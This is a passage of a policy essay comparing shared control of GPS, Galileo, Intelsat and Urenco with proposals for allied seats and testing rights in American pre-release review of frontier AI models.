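Buyers have valued shared control most, and the United States has been least willing to give it. It refused Europe any share in controlling GPS. It did offer a say in modernising the system, but Europe still built Galileo. Intelsat had many members, but an American company managed it and at first held most of the votes. Sharing control has worked better among partners of similar weight, such as the three governments behind Urenco, which has lasted for more than fifty years.

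An article in War on the Rocks calls for a standing American body to review models, in place of voluntary requests and sudden orders. Allies would gain more from it if they had seats and a legal right to test each model before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the June executive order gives the American government a first look at new models, ahead of any trusted partner. Britain's institute had the expertise and the companies' cooperation, but a White House request was still enough to interrupt its access.
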